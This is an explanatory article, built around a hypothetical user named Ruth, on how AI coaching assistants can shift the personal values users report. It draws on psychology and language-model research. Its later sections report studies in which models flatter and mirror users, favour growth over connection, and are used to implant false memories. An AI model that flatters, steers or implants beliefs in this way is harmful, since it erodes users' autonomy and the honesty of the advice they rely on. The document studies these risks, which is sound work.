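# How AI coaches help people find their values, and how they can steer the answer

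## AI coaches, personal values and what steering means

An AI coach is a conversational program, built on a large language model, that helps people think through their goals and decisions. Some companies sell such programs as coaches. General assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do similar work when people bring them personal dilemmas, and some users also ask them for help finding out what they really value. The assistant then has to choose a question to ask, a scene to imagine or an old message to bring up, and its choice can influence the answer. So what a user discovers about herself may come partly from the program, though how much is an open question.

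Take a woman called Ruth. A company in another city has offered her a better-paid job, and her partner wants to stay where they live now. Ruth asks an assistant what matters most to her. (Her dilemma comes from Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, an experiment on conversations of this kind.)

In a reflective interview, which coaches call non-directive, the assistant asks questions and restates what it hears, but recommends nothing. It might ask when Ruth last felt proud of her work, or what she would miss about an ordinary Tuesday at home. Those questions lead to different conversations, and the assistant chooses which one to ask.

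The assistant could also play Ruth at seventy, looking back. To do that, it has to decide whether the older Ruth took the job, whether the couple lasted and what she regrets, none of which Ruth supplied.

Or it could search her old notes and chats for patterns. The material is her own, but the model still selects which entries to use and names the pattern. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) describes a version of this in which 20 people texted a chatbot for a month and a model then inferred their values from the chats.

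Plenty of people are in a position to try any of these. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, found that 65% of US adults had used a language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. The Pew Research Center's figure, which TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) reported in June, is lower: 49% use chatbots, against 33% two years before. (The surveys presumably worded the question differently.)

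Personal use is less common. According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026), 27% of US adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social interactions with these systems, a category that includes asking for advice on important life issues. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, counted conversations instead of people. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million chats from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 from distinct users. In roughly 38,000 of those, or about 6%, somebody asked what to do in their own life. Careers made up 26% of these personalRequests and relationships 12%, and Ruth's question involves both.

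None of these counts separates out people asking about their values or measures how the advice affected them. Anthropic's researchers note that they cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind. A Korean recruitment service came a little closer by asking 1,110 Generation Z job seekers about their use of AI. 김 (2026) reported in *"사람보다 네가 더 좋아"…AI에게 속마음 털어놓는 시대* that 70% had confided worries to it and that 76% of those had acted on its advice. In Rainie and Anderson's American survey, 22% of users said they had felt manipulated, but this is weak evidence either way because people can miss real influence or suspect it wrongly.

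### Values as a ranking

We can't say that an assistant changed Ruth's values without defining what a value is and measuring hers. Most of the research here uses psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which defines a value as a broad aim, such as security or achievement, that a person treats as important across situations. Nearly everyone cares about nearly all of these values to some degree, but people rank them differently. The ranking matters when two values conflict, as Ruth's do.

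*A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) traces values to three needs that every society has to meet: bodily needs, coordination between people, and the survival of groups. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. One action can serve two neighbouring values, such as novelty and pleasure, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. The circle is continuous, like a colour wheel, so where to divide it is partly a matter of convenience. Schwartz's original 1992 theory divided it into ten values. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divided it into 19 and tested the result on 6,059 people in ten countries.

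| Group | Values in it | Half of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | self-direction in thought, self-direction in action, stimulation, hedonism | personal focus |
| Self-enhancement | achievement, power over people, power through resources | personal focus |
| Conservation | personal security, societal security, tradition, conformity to rules, conformity to other people | social focus |
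| Self-transcendence | caring for one's own circle, being dependable to it, concern for all people, protecting nature, tolerance | social focus |
| On a border between groups | face (protecting one's public image), humility | usually left out of the split |

Personal focus covers a person's own interests and freedom. Social focus covers caring for others and maintaining order and tradition. Ruth's job offer appeals mostly to the personal side, through achievement and money, while her partner's wish appeals mostly to the social side, through caring and dependability.

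The split between personal and social values is rougher than it looks in the table. Schwartz and colleagues count personal security as personal because it concerns outcomes for oneself, but it belongs to the conservation group, which Rahman and colleagues count entirely as social. If Ruth wants to stay because her neighbourhood feels safe, they would score her motive as social. A choice also doesn't reveal the value behind it. She might take the job to support her partner, or stay to avoid the trouble of packing.

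### How the questionnaire turns answers into priorities

The usual instrument is the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR). It has 57 one-sentence portraits, three for each value, like "It is important to her never to annoy anyone." Respondents rate how much the person in each resembles them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) explain that the word "values" never appears because many people have never put theirs into words but still recognise them in somebody else.

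Raw ratings have a flaw, which is that some people give high marks to everything. Schwartz's remedy, called centring, is to subtract each person's average rating from their scores. Suppose Ruth and her partner fill in the 19-portrait short form that Rahman and colleagues made, with one portrait per value, and he marks every portrait exactly one point higher than she does:

| Group | Portraits | Ruth's average | Partner's average | Centred score, both |
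|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | 4 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| Self-enhancement | 3 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| Conservation | 5 | 3.6 | 4.6 | −0.4 |
| Self-transcendence | 5 | 4.8 | 5.8 | +0.8 |
| Face and humility | 2 | 3.0 | 4.0 | −1.0 |
| All portraits | 19 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |

In the raw scores, he cares more about success (5.0) than she does about other people (4.8). If we subtract each person's average from their scores, the two have identical priorities.

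Rahman and colleagues then boil the profile down to one number, personal focus minus social focus, weighting each group by its number of portraits:

$$\frac{4\,\text{Openness} + 3\,\text{Self-enhancement}}{7} - \frac{5\,\text{Conservation} + 5\,\text{Self-transcendence}}{10}$$

Ruth scores 0 − 0.2 = −0.2, slightly on the social side. Suppose she talks to an assistant and afterwards marks the three self-enhancement portraits one step higher, leaving her answers to the other sixteen unchanged. Her score becomes +0.23, which is on the other side of the midpoint. A shift of a few tenths in an experiment can therefore come from a change in answers as small as this one.

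Her overall average has risen from 4.0 to 4.16, so her centred self-transcendence score falls from 0.80 to 0.64, although she rated those portraits exactly as before. Centred scores are relative, so a gain in one place means a loss elsewhere. The drop doesn't mean that she cares less about other people.

Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, object that the average rating that centring discards can be meaningful. A person who rates everything low may be less guided by values than a person who rates everything high. Schwartz answers that behaviour follows from trade-offs, so researchers should measure relative importance. That seems right for Ruth's choice between two goods, whether respondents give high ratings freely or sparingly. But if an assistant made all her values feel equally more urgent, the centred scores would not show it.

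The four groups are also measured more reliably than the single values. Across 49 cultural groups and 53,472 people, Schwartz and Cieciuch found that answers to the portraits within each of the four groups were consistent everywhere. Achievement, the value most obviously at stake in a job offer, was among the four least consistent of the 19 values. A score below zero is often normal. In the typical cultural group, power over people scored about −1.4 and caring for one's own circle about +0.8.

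### What an assistant consists of

An AI assistant is built on a language model, a program that has learned from a large body of text to produce plausible continuations. Developers train it further on judgements about which answers are better. Tay (2025) warns in *Psychological Sciences researcher* that when people supply these judgements, the model learns to match what users already believe. Models can also supply these judgements. To improve relationship advice, Anthropic's researchers had Claude write two answers to each invented scenario and had a separate copy of Claude grade them against the company's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave.

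At the start of a conversation, the trained model also receives written instructions from the operator, which the user usually doesn't see. In their experiment, Rahman and colleagues instructed the model to act as a "thinking partner" and never settle the dilemma. Many assistants also have a memory. Yun and colleagues describe how the system stores notes or past chats and later gives some of them back to the model. The last input is the current conversation, the only part that Ruth helps to write. A leaning can enter at any of these points, and researchers have measured several leanings in the models themselves.

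### What counts as steering

Steering is a change in a user's stated values caused by the assistant's choices rather than by the user's evidence or reasons. It can happen without anyone intending it. Detecting it requires comparing the values a user states when using the assistant with those the same person states without it, with a different model, and some weeks later.

Say Ruth's score does go from −0.20 to +0.23 over an evening with the assistant. An evening alone with the same dilemma might have moved her too, since people seem to build some of their values while answering questions about them. Nobody can run both evenings with one Ruth, so experimenters compare groups. Rahman and colleagues had 200 US adults advise a stranger on a dilemma and answer a set of portraits. Then 150 of them discussed a second dilemma with a model while 50 read a fixed AI-written text about it, and all of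 them gave advice and answered again. The estimate is the change in one group minus the change in the other:

$$(\text{chat}_{\text{after}} - \text{chat}_{\text{before}}) - (\text{text}_{\text{after}} - \text{text}_{\text{before}})$$

The comparison group also read AI-written text, so the estimate measures what conversation adds but leaves out any effect of the text itself. The people who had the conversation spent a median of 3.7 minutes longer on the task, and the extra thinking time could explain some of any difference. The result is also an average over other people's dilemmas, so it can't show what happened to Ruth.

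It is easier to swap the model, as Rahman and colleagues did when they gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same instructions and the same opening message. If one model leads people like Ruth to achievement and another leads them to loyalty, the users can't have caused the difference. Agreement between models proves less. The models may all have identified values Ruth already held, or they may share a leaning because they learned from similar text.

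Schwartz allows that a person's priorities in a given situation vary around a steadier, general ranking. A shift that disappears within a few weeks probably affected only the situational priorities. It could still do harm, because Ruth may have signed the contract in the meantime. A lasting shift is harder to interpret. She may have learned something true about herself, or the assistant may have stored its own summary of her and fed it back in every later chat. Rahman and colleagues measured again only one task later, in sessions with a median length of 29 minutes, so their study can't show whether a shift lasts for weeks.

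Persuasion differs from steering, though a persuader who hides the aim is doing both. A persuader wants someone to reach a particular conclusion. If an assistant argues openly for taking the job, Ruth can see its position and dispute it. An assistant can steer her without favoring any conclusion, and even one told to stay neutral can do so through the order of its questions.

Honest new information can change Ruth's decision without changing her values. If the assistant mentions that the new employer allows three days a week from home, for example, she may change her mind about the job because she has learned a relevant fact. But the assistant could still shift her priorities through its choice of which true things to say. Rahman and colleagues note that an exchange can look balanced and still dwell on one side. Ruth might hear five true remarks about careers and only one about the relationship.

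The hardest case is a change that Ruth would endorse. Suppose the model chooses a question that makes her see that for years she has taken her partner's wishes for her own, and her answer changes as a result. She may still say that the new answer is what she thinks after learning how the change happened, including which other questions the model might have asked and where other models tend to lead people. If so, she has a reason of her own, and calling the change steering would be a mistake. A weakness of this test is that Ruth has already changed by the time she approves, and somebody nudged towards ambition may well approve of ambition. Her approval counts for more if she still gives it weeks later, away from the assistant.

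## How easily people's stated values move

How much an assistant contributes to Ruth's answer depends partly on how firm that answer was before she asked. Psychologists have two views of how people answer questions about their values. One is that Ruth already has her values and a good question helps her find them. The other is that she starts with a few general concerns and works out the rest as she answers, so the question partly shapes what she says.

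In *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* (1991), Baruch Fischhoff argued that whether people already have an answer or improvise one depends on the topic. They tend to have ready answers about things they know well, have lived with and can judge from a single role. They have to improvise when a matter is new to them or sets one of their roles against another. Ruth falls somewhere in the middle. She has surely thought about money and her partner, but she has never lived in the other city, and the offer sets her career against her relationship.

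### Preferences that change with the question

The best-known evidence for improvising comes from gambling. The psychologist Paul Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), reviewed two decades of experiments in which researchers asked for the same preference in two different ways. For one of them, he and Sarah Lichtenstein went to a Las Vegas casino and offered gamblers pairs of bets. In this pair each chip was worth 25 cents:

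| Bet | If it wins | If it loses | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 11 in 12 chance of gaining 12 chips | 1 in 12 chance of losing 24 | +9 chips |
| Long shot | 2 in 12 chance of gaining 79 chips | 10 in 12 chance of losing 5 | +9 chips |

Both bets earn nine chips on average, so neither is the wrong one to pick, and the gamblers picked them about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had picked the safe bet wanted more money for the long shot, which they had turned down.

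Two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, ran experiments designed to discredit this finding. They paid people extra to take care, and had economists run the sessions in case psychologists made people behave oddly, but people still reversed their preferences. Later teams eliminated the reversals, but only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Nobody gets that much practice at deciding whether to move to another city for a job.

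Slovic's explanation is that each way of asking draws attention to something different. People focus on the sums of money when they set a price, and look for a reason when they choose. In one study, 41% of respondents chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer. A coach could ask Ruth what salary would make the move worthwhile, or which decision she would find easier to defend to a friend. Both are fair questions, but going by these results, she might well rank her options differently depending on which one she is asked.

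Slovic argues that when people have no ready ranking of their options, they form their preferences as they are asked for them, like the umpire in a joke who says of pitches that "they ain't nothing till I call them." He counts jobs and careers among such options. But his experiments are about preferences between particular options, and Schwartz's values are much broader. Ruth could be unsure what the job is worth to her and still be sure that she cares about her partner.

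### The case for stable values

People's answers about their values stay fairly close to those they gave years earlier, which would be unlikely if they made up their values afresh each time. In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) surveyed 1,599 Dutch adults seven times between 2008 and 2020. For each person, they compared the order of nine values at the start and end of the study, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average was 0.61 and the median 0.70. Baby boomers scored 0.64 and Millennials, who were 28 or younger in 2008, scored 0.48.

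Part of that stability comes from priorities that people share. On average, the sample ranked caring for close others highest and excitement and power lowest, so two strangers' rankings would also look somewhat alike. A second measure avoids this problem by tracking whether people who cared more than others about a value, such as achievement, still did so later. Averaged over the nine values, the correlation was about 0.53 between consecutive surveys, which were one to three years apart, and 0.44 over the full twelve years.

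Those two numbers are surprisingly close together. If priorities drifted steadily, twelve years should have done far more damage than one or two. A rough way to make sense of this is to treat every answer as the sum of a lasting part and a part that belongs to the occasion. If the lasting part never changes, the correlation between any two surveys is

$$r = \frac{\text{variance of the lasting part}}{\text{variance of the lasting part} + \text{variance of the occasional part}}$$

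With *r* at 0.53, a little over half of the variation between people on a given day is lasting. The rest comes from measurement error and from things particular to that day, such as a mood, a news story, or a hasty reading of the question. The measurement error was probably large, because the survey had only one item for power and one for excitement. Both of the psychologists' views could therefore be partly right, with Ruth's ranking fairly steady but any single measurement of it quite noisy.

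The Dutch figures may slightly overstate how stable values are. Leijen and colleagues could only use people who answered all seven surveys, about a quarter of the original panel. These people were older than the panel as a whole, and older people's values changed less. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) found in two German panels that values keep developing in adulthood, though more slowly than before it. Long studies like these are rare. According to *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, most studies that follow adults over time cover three months to three years.

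There are also reasons to expect people's values to stay stable. Russo, Danioni and colleagues (2022) point out in *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* that people are generally satisfied with their values and so have no motive to change them. People also remember events that fit their values more vividly than events that don't.

### What happens when people give reasons

People's stated values are noisy partly because many people have never had to defend them. In *Values as truisms*, Maio and Olson (1998) proposed that values are beliefs that nearly everyone shares and hardly anyone questions. Someone who has always thought helpfulness important may have no ready answer when a researcher asks why.

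In their first experiment, Maio and Olson asked people to analyse their reasons for holding particular values, and the values changed. To test their explanation, they gave some participants in the second experiment supporting arguments beforehand. Only participants without these arguments changed their values when they analysed their reasons. In the third experiment, the effect appeared across a range of personality differences. Russo and colleagues, who summarise the three experiments, report that the self-transcendence values people reasoned about became more important to them.

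*Effects of Introspecting About Reasons* (Wilson et al., 1995) suggests how this might work for attitudes generally. A person asked for reasons attends to the thoughts that come to mind most easily and infers her attitude from them. If Ruth argued with her partner that morning, the reasons she could most easily think of for valuing loyalty would be poor ones. By this account, she could conclude that loyalty matters less to her than it did the day before.

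Having reasons ready can also protect a value. In *The vulnerability of values to attack* (Bernard, Maio and Olson, 2003), people read an essay arguing against equality. Some had first written down reasons in favour of equality, and others had worked through reasons against it. Both groups resisted the essay better than people who had done neither, by a little over half a standard deviation. So if Ruth thinks hard in a session about why she values something, the value may shift that evening and may then be harder for anyone, including the next assistant, to shift later.

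The second answer isn't necessarily worse than the first. In *When Does Introspection Bear Fruit?*, Hixon and Swann (1993) found that people who reflected on themselves then gave self-descriptions that matched their friends' descriptions more closely, though this depended on the kind of reflection and how long it lasted. Friends are a useful check on whether somebody is shy, but it is less clear who could check whether Ruth ranks security above achievement.

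### Exercises designed to change values

Other researchers have set out to change people's values. Russo and colleagues reviewed 25 such experiments from 14 articles, nearly all run in laboratories and mostly on university students. In one, researchers showed participants a made-up ranking in which their peers put a certain group of values first, and had them explain in writing why their peers might think so. Participants then gave those values more importance and opposing values less. In other experiments, people became more concerned for others after thinking about their own death or recalling a parent comforting them.

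Effect sizes for several of the experiments are given as Cohen's *d*, which measures a difference in standard deviations, the typical spread of scores. A *d* of 0.5 is a difference of half a standard deviation.

| What participants did | What changed | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Bicultural participants saw pictures of Western culture | Personal-focus values rose | 0.40 |
| Bicultural participants saw pictures of Chinese culture | Social-focus values rose | 0.43 |
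| Watched scenes from the film *Into the Wild* | Concern for all people and nature rose | 0.40 |
| The same scenes | Conservation values fell | 0.53 |
| Spent 30 minutes on exercises about helping others | Self-transcendence values rose | 0.53 |

The last row is from Arieli, Grant and Sagiv (2014). Participants read evidence that caring for others has benefits and that most people do more of it than one would think. They ticked off helpful things they had done, wrote about one of them, and then wrote an essay to persuade a panel of reviewers that kindness matters. A comparison group did similar exercises about personality. In another experiment, participants also became more willing to help, which suggests that they weren't only saying what the researchers wanted to hear. In a third, the difference in values remained four weeks later, at 0.43.

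That result matters for coaching because half an hour is about as long as a session. But the exercise used four methods in turn to push people openly towards values that most people already approve of. Fourteen of the 25 experiments tried to raise self-transcendence values alone. Hardly any of the 25 show how easily somebody could be made more ambitious or more cautious.

The 25 experiments are also weaker evidence than they might appear. Seven took no measurement beforehand, and only a couple measured again after several weeks or months. The review left out unpublished work, and failed experiments tend to go unpublished. Some experiments did partly fail. For example, people asked to recall a time when they had doubted the value of freedom became less confident about it but rated it just as favourably.

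### Defending an answer one never gave

A coach that restates what it hears will sometimes restate it wrongly, and Ruth may not notice. *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, shows how this can happen. The researchers gave 120 people pairs of photographed faces and asked which was more attractive. In three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the face they had just rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants caught about 13% of the swaps on the spot, and no more than 26% even counting those they later claimed to have noticed. When they missed a swap, they explained why they had chosen the face they had actually rejected, sometimes pointing to features that only that face had. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness.

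Choosing between faces matters little to most people, so Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tested moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). They asked 160 people to rate their agreement with twelve statements on a paper form. A hidden slip of paper then reversed the meaning of two statements but left the ratings unchanged. When the participants read their answers back and discussed them, 69% missed at least one of the two reversals, and many of them argued fluently for the opposite of the opinion they had given a few minutes earlier.

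A later study by Strandberg and colleagues, *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), is closer to coaching. The researchers altered people's answers about political issues, and participants corrected only about half of the changes. A week later, their opinions had moved towards the altered answers. The shift was considerably larger among people the researchers had asked to give arguments for the altered view. A coach that misread Ruth as putting security first, and then asked her to explain why, would accidentally do much the same thing.

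However, when Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces in 2013, a trained interviewer first helped participants describe in detail how they had made some of their choices. For those choices, participants detected the swap 80% of the time. So choice blindness isn't a fixed limit on self-knowledge, and a careful interview can apparently reduce it a lot. The study doesn't show whether a chatbot could interview people as well as a trained interviewer.

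Two older ideas help to explain why arguing for a view strengthens it. One is self-perception, the idea that people work out what they think partly by observing what they do, much as they would with somebody else. The other is "saying is believing." In the classic 1978 experiment by Tory Higgins and William Rholes, students described a man to a listener who supposedly liked or disliked him. They slanted the description to suit the listener, and afterwards their own impression of the man had the same slant. Rahman and colleagues think something similar could happen when people reuse a model's wording in their own writing. If Ruth writes about her values in terms the assistant offered, she may later take what she wrote as evidence of what she thinks.

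People have long written such paragraphs in diaries. *Knowing oneself with and through AI* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that a chatbot differs from a diary because it responds to particular points, asks questions and offers interpretations, and so helps shape the story a person tells about herself.

### Chatbots and people's pictures of themselves

The most direct test of that idea so far concerns personality. In *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) asked 92 US adults to rate themselves from 0 to 100% on 20 traits. Each then chatted for about nine minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since surpassed by newer ones, and rated themselves again. Half were given personal topics, such as what they would do if time and money were no object, a question a coach could easily ask. The other half were given topics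 such as why cats are popular on the internet.

The researchers also had GPT-4o fill in the same 20 ratings a hundred times and took the averages as its personality. They then added up the gaps between person and chatbot, with the sliders running from 0 to 1:

$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{20} \left| \text{person}_i - \text{chatbot}_i \right|$$

After personal conversations, *D* fell from 4.19 to 3.83, meaning that people described themselves as more like the chatbot. After impersonal ones, it fell only from 4.55 to 4.38, a drop that could have been chance. Participants also became slightly more like one another. Of the 46 people who had discussed personal topics, 33 said they had noticed no change in how they saw themselves. The chats hardly ever mentioned the traits by name, so GPT-4o can't have caused the shift simply by telling people what they were like.

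The effect is small. Spread over 20 traits, the move towards the chatbot comes to about 1.8 points on a 100-point slider, while people's two ratings of the same trait differed by nearly 8 points on average, in either direction. The experiment also can't rule out a simpler explanation. If GPT-4o describes itself as cheerful and kind, and people feel rather cheerful and kind after talking about their dreams, they will move towards its profile without having picked up anything from it. Separating the two explanations would require giving different people chatbots with different personalities, but Li and colleagues used only the default one. They describe the shifts as short-term states. Traits are also not the same as values, since a person can come to see herself as more outgoing without caring any more about excitement or success.

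Research on false memories has found larger effects, although in a more artificial setting. In 2024 Samantha Chan, Pat Pataranutaporn, the memory researcher Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues showed 200 people a video of a robbery and then questioned some of them about it. Five of the questions contained false information. One implied that the robbers had come by car, when they had walked. People interviewed by a language-model chatbot instructed to agree with their answers formed 1.7 times as many false memories as people who answered the same questions in a survey, and more than three times as many as people who were not questioned. The number in the chatbot group had not fallen a week later.

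The same group followed this up in 2025 with an experiment on 180 people who had read an article. Some then read a summary of it that contained false details, and others discussed it with a chatbot that slipped false details into the conversation. The chatbot produced more false recollections than the summary did. The researchers planted the errors in both studies, so the results don't show how often an ordinary assistant would introduce them. They do suggest that people are more likely to remember a false detail as true when it comes up in conversation. This matters for Ruth because much of a coaching conversation is about the past. If she says only that she was bored in her last job, and the assistant asks how she coped with feeling trapped, she may begin to remember having felt trapped. There is no recording of how she felt to check that memory against, as there was a video for the witnesses.

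### A single session with a coach

One evening seems unlikely to rearrange Ruth's general ranking of values. Russo and colleagues note that lasting change usually comes from something gradual and repeated, and a ranking that stays fairly stable over twelve years has presumably lasted through many conversations. One session could more plausibly change the part of her answer that depends on the occasion, which may be nearly half of it, going by the Dutch figures.

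The exercises that Russo and colleagues reviewed probably overstate what a coach would do by accident, because nearly all of them were designed to change particular values. Rahman and colleagues did find a shift with models instructed to stay neutral, but it was short-lived. The exercises may also overstate the effect on Ruth, who is thinking about her own life, has more at stake than a student earning course credit, and has a partner who will tell her when she sounds unlike herself. But people who ask an assistant what they value are more likely than most to be unsure of the answer, and if Maio and Olson are right, those who have never worked out the reasons for their values are the easiest to move. Many people also use the same assistant every day, so a single session is the wrong thing to measure, and none of these experiments followed people through months of such conversations.

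Doctors face a version of this problem. Slovic discusses the philosopher Douglas MacLean, who considered what happens to informed consent if patients form their preferences during the consultation. In that case a doctor can't just supply the facts, because the way she presents them helps form the preference. MacLean thought she should do this knowingly and without dominating the patient, though he had no simple rules for how. Slovic suggests that patients should work towards a strong rationale for their decision, partly because it may protect them from regret. The choice blindness experiments are a reason to be careful with that advice, since people can also produce a convincing rationale for a choice they never made. Ruth could leave the session with excellent reasons for taking the job, and feel quite sure of them, but she couldn't infer much from that about where they came from.

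## The value leanings that language models bring

Some of Ruth's reasons may come from the model. Even before she types anything, a language model is more likely to generate some statements about what people value than others. This tendency is its model prior, and if it favours ambition, the conversation is biased towards the job from the start.

### Where a leaning can enter

Language models' value leanings probably start with their training text. In *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and Cho (2026) found that models keep much the same moral leanings whatever character someone asks them to play. They think one cause is that a model learns to produce the most likely continuation, so it tends to give the answer to a moral question that is most common in its training text. Much of that text is Western and puts individual rights above loyalty and authority.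 It presumably also contains more about careers than about what people owe their partners.

The people whose ratings guide a model's further training bring their own norms to it. In 2023 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared language models with American opinion polls and found that this training had moved OpenAI's models towards the opinions of liberal, well-educated and well-off people. The training also seems to make models more consistent on some topics than on others. According to *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024), models without such training were about equally consistent on every topic, while trained models answered consistently about women's rights but less so about euthanasia, much as 84 human participants did.

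Developers can't easily use ratings to instil only one value. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behavior* (2026) trained models on the parts of existing rating data that expressed one of 15 values. The models also picked up related values, and sometimes contrary ones. Training on any of the values made the models more validating and more sycophantic, meaning quicker to agree or flatter. A company that trains its coach to be more caring may therefore also make it more likely to flatter Ruth.

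Developers also write down the character a model should have and train it to match. Anthropic wants Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025) examined Claude's answers to real users and most often found the values of helpfulness, professionalism and transparency. The guidance therefore seems to work, but it doesn't settle much for Ruth, because a helpful and professional answer could favour either city.

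The coaching company's own instructions come last. The nearest evidence on what these can change is the role-play experiment by Lee and colleagues, who tested seven models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. They had each model answer the PVQ-RR and a questionnaire about morality as 200 invented people, with random ages, jobs, religions and countries. On average, about 60% of a model's answers landed on one of the six options. Lee and colleagues measured this clustering on the moral questionnaire with an inertia index:

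$$I = 1 - \frac{H}{\log_2 6}$$

Here *H* is entropy, which measures how widely the answers spread over the six options. The index is 1 if every invented person gives the same answer and 0 if the answers spread evenly over all six options. An even split between two options gives 0.61, and among four, 0.23. Fairness scored 0.50 and avoiding harm 0.46, while authority, purity and loyalty to one's group all scored about 0.2 or less.

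Some values did change with the character a model played. In a smaller analysis of three models, a character's religion had a very large effect on the score for tradition (*d* = 1.42), which averaged 2.48 for non-religious characters and 4.32 for Orthodox Christians. Religion had only a small effect on concern for all people (*d* = 0.32). A coaching company could therefore probably get a model to give more weight to tradition by telling it to, although the model might produce a stereotype of a traditional person. But the models were filling in questionnaires in character, which is different from advising Ruth, and a company's instructions can be much longer than a few lines about age and religion.

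### Growth against connection

Several studies have tested which values models favour when two values conflict. *Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used 5,728 dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums. One dilemma, much like Ruth's, was whether to move to a city or stay in a small town. GPT-4o named the main value behind each option, in this case fulfilment for the city and stability for the town. The researchers then sorted the 2,288 values it named into four groups that roughly match Schwartz's: growth, achievement, security and connection.

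Three models had to pick one option in each dilemma, without explaining why. For any two groups, the win rate is the share of their contests that a group won:

$$R_{ij} = \frac{\text{times the model chose } i \text{ over } j}{\text{dilemmas with } i \text{ against } j}$$

A group's overall score is the average of its win rates against the other three, so 0.5 means no preference. Growth scored higher than connection everywhere:

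| Growth's score minus connection's | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four forums | 0.125 | 0.159 | 0.199 |
| Career advice | 0.181 | 0.205 | 0.239 |
| Friendship advice | 0.337 | 0.345 | 0.325 |
| Women's advice | 0.069 | 0.091 | 0.130 |
| Men's advice | 0.162 | 0.141 | 0.190 |

A gap of 0.2 would mean, for example, that growth won 60% of its contests and connection won 40%. Only DeepSeek's gap in men's advice could plausibly be due to chance. In career advice, growth also outscored security, by between 0.134 and 0.176.

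Chen and colleagues took only the dilemmas from the forums and didn't compare the models' choices with what people there advised, so we can't tell how much of the gap is a leaning in the models. People who ask strangers whether to keep a friend often have a bad friend, and a sensible person might also tell them to end the friendship. That could be why the gap is widest in friendship advice. People who ask whether to quit a job may likewise have good reasons to quit. The results therefore don't establish that these models would tell Ruth to move to the new city.

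### What models do with a user's own values

A coach mostly responds to what the user has said and rarely gives one-word verdicts. Huang and colleagues studied how Claude does this. They started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answer depended more on judgement than on fact. A Claude model then listed the values that the user and Claude each expressed, and classified how Claude responded to the user's values. The last column shows how often Claude expressed the same value as the user, which Huang and colleagues call mirroring.

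| Claude's response | Share of all 308,210 | Share of those with a user value to respond to | Mirroring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong or mild support | 42.7% | 66% | 20.1% |
| Neutral acknowledgment | 9.6% | 15% | not given |
| Reframing | 6.6% | 10% | 15.3% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% | 4% | not given |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% | 5% | 1.2% |

So if Ruth opens by saying that she wants to grow, the most likely response builds on that value. Huang and colleagues leave open whether such mirroring is appropriate responsiveness or sycophancy. Their method also doesn't record whether the user or Claude raised a value first, so in some of these conversations the user may have been mirroring Claude.

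Reframing, which means acknowledging a concern while pointing the user towards another way of seeing it, was especially common in conversations about mental health and relationships. When people asked for relationship advice, Claude brought up "healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect" far more than it did elsewhere. That advice is sensible, but it is based on a view of a couple as two individuals negotiating terms, and Ruth might prefer to start from loyalty or from what she has promised. Claude stated its values most openly when it reframed or resisted, and tended to leave them implicit when it supported the user. This would make a leaning harder to spot in the conversations that feel most agreeable.

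These results come from using Claude models to evaluate Claude, mostly a version that Anthropic has since replaced. Human reviewers agreed with 98.8% of the extracted values they checked, but this agreement shows only that the labels were reasonable. A different model might have extracted other values from the same conversations.

A coach also restates what a user has said, and a restatement can change the values in it. *LLMs Homogenize Values in Constructive Arguments on Value-Laden Topics* (Shahid, Zhang and Vashistha, 2025) reports a study with 465 people in India and the United States. Some of them wrote comments about same-sex marriage or Islam, and GPT-4 rewrote the comments to be constructive. The researchers labelled the value behind each passage in 336 originals and their rewrites. Security fell from 18% of the labelled passages to 11%, tradition from 10% to 5% and conformity from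 6% to 2%. Care for others' welfare rose from 12% to 21%, and concern for equality and tolerance from 30% to 43%.

Overall the shift was small, with a φ of 0.24 (0.1 counts as small, 0.3 as medium and 0.5 as large). It was larger in comments by opponents of same-sex marriage, where φ was 0.45 and tradition fell from 30% to 9%. One rewrite changed an Indian participant's argument that such marriages would harm the country's heritage into an argument that they wouldn't.

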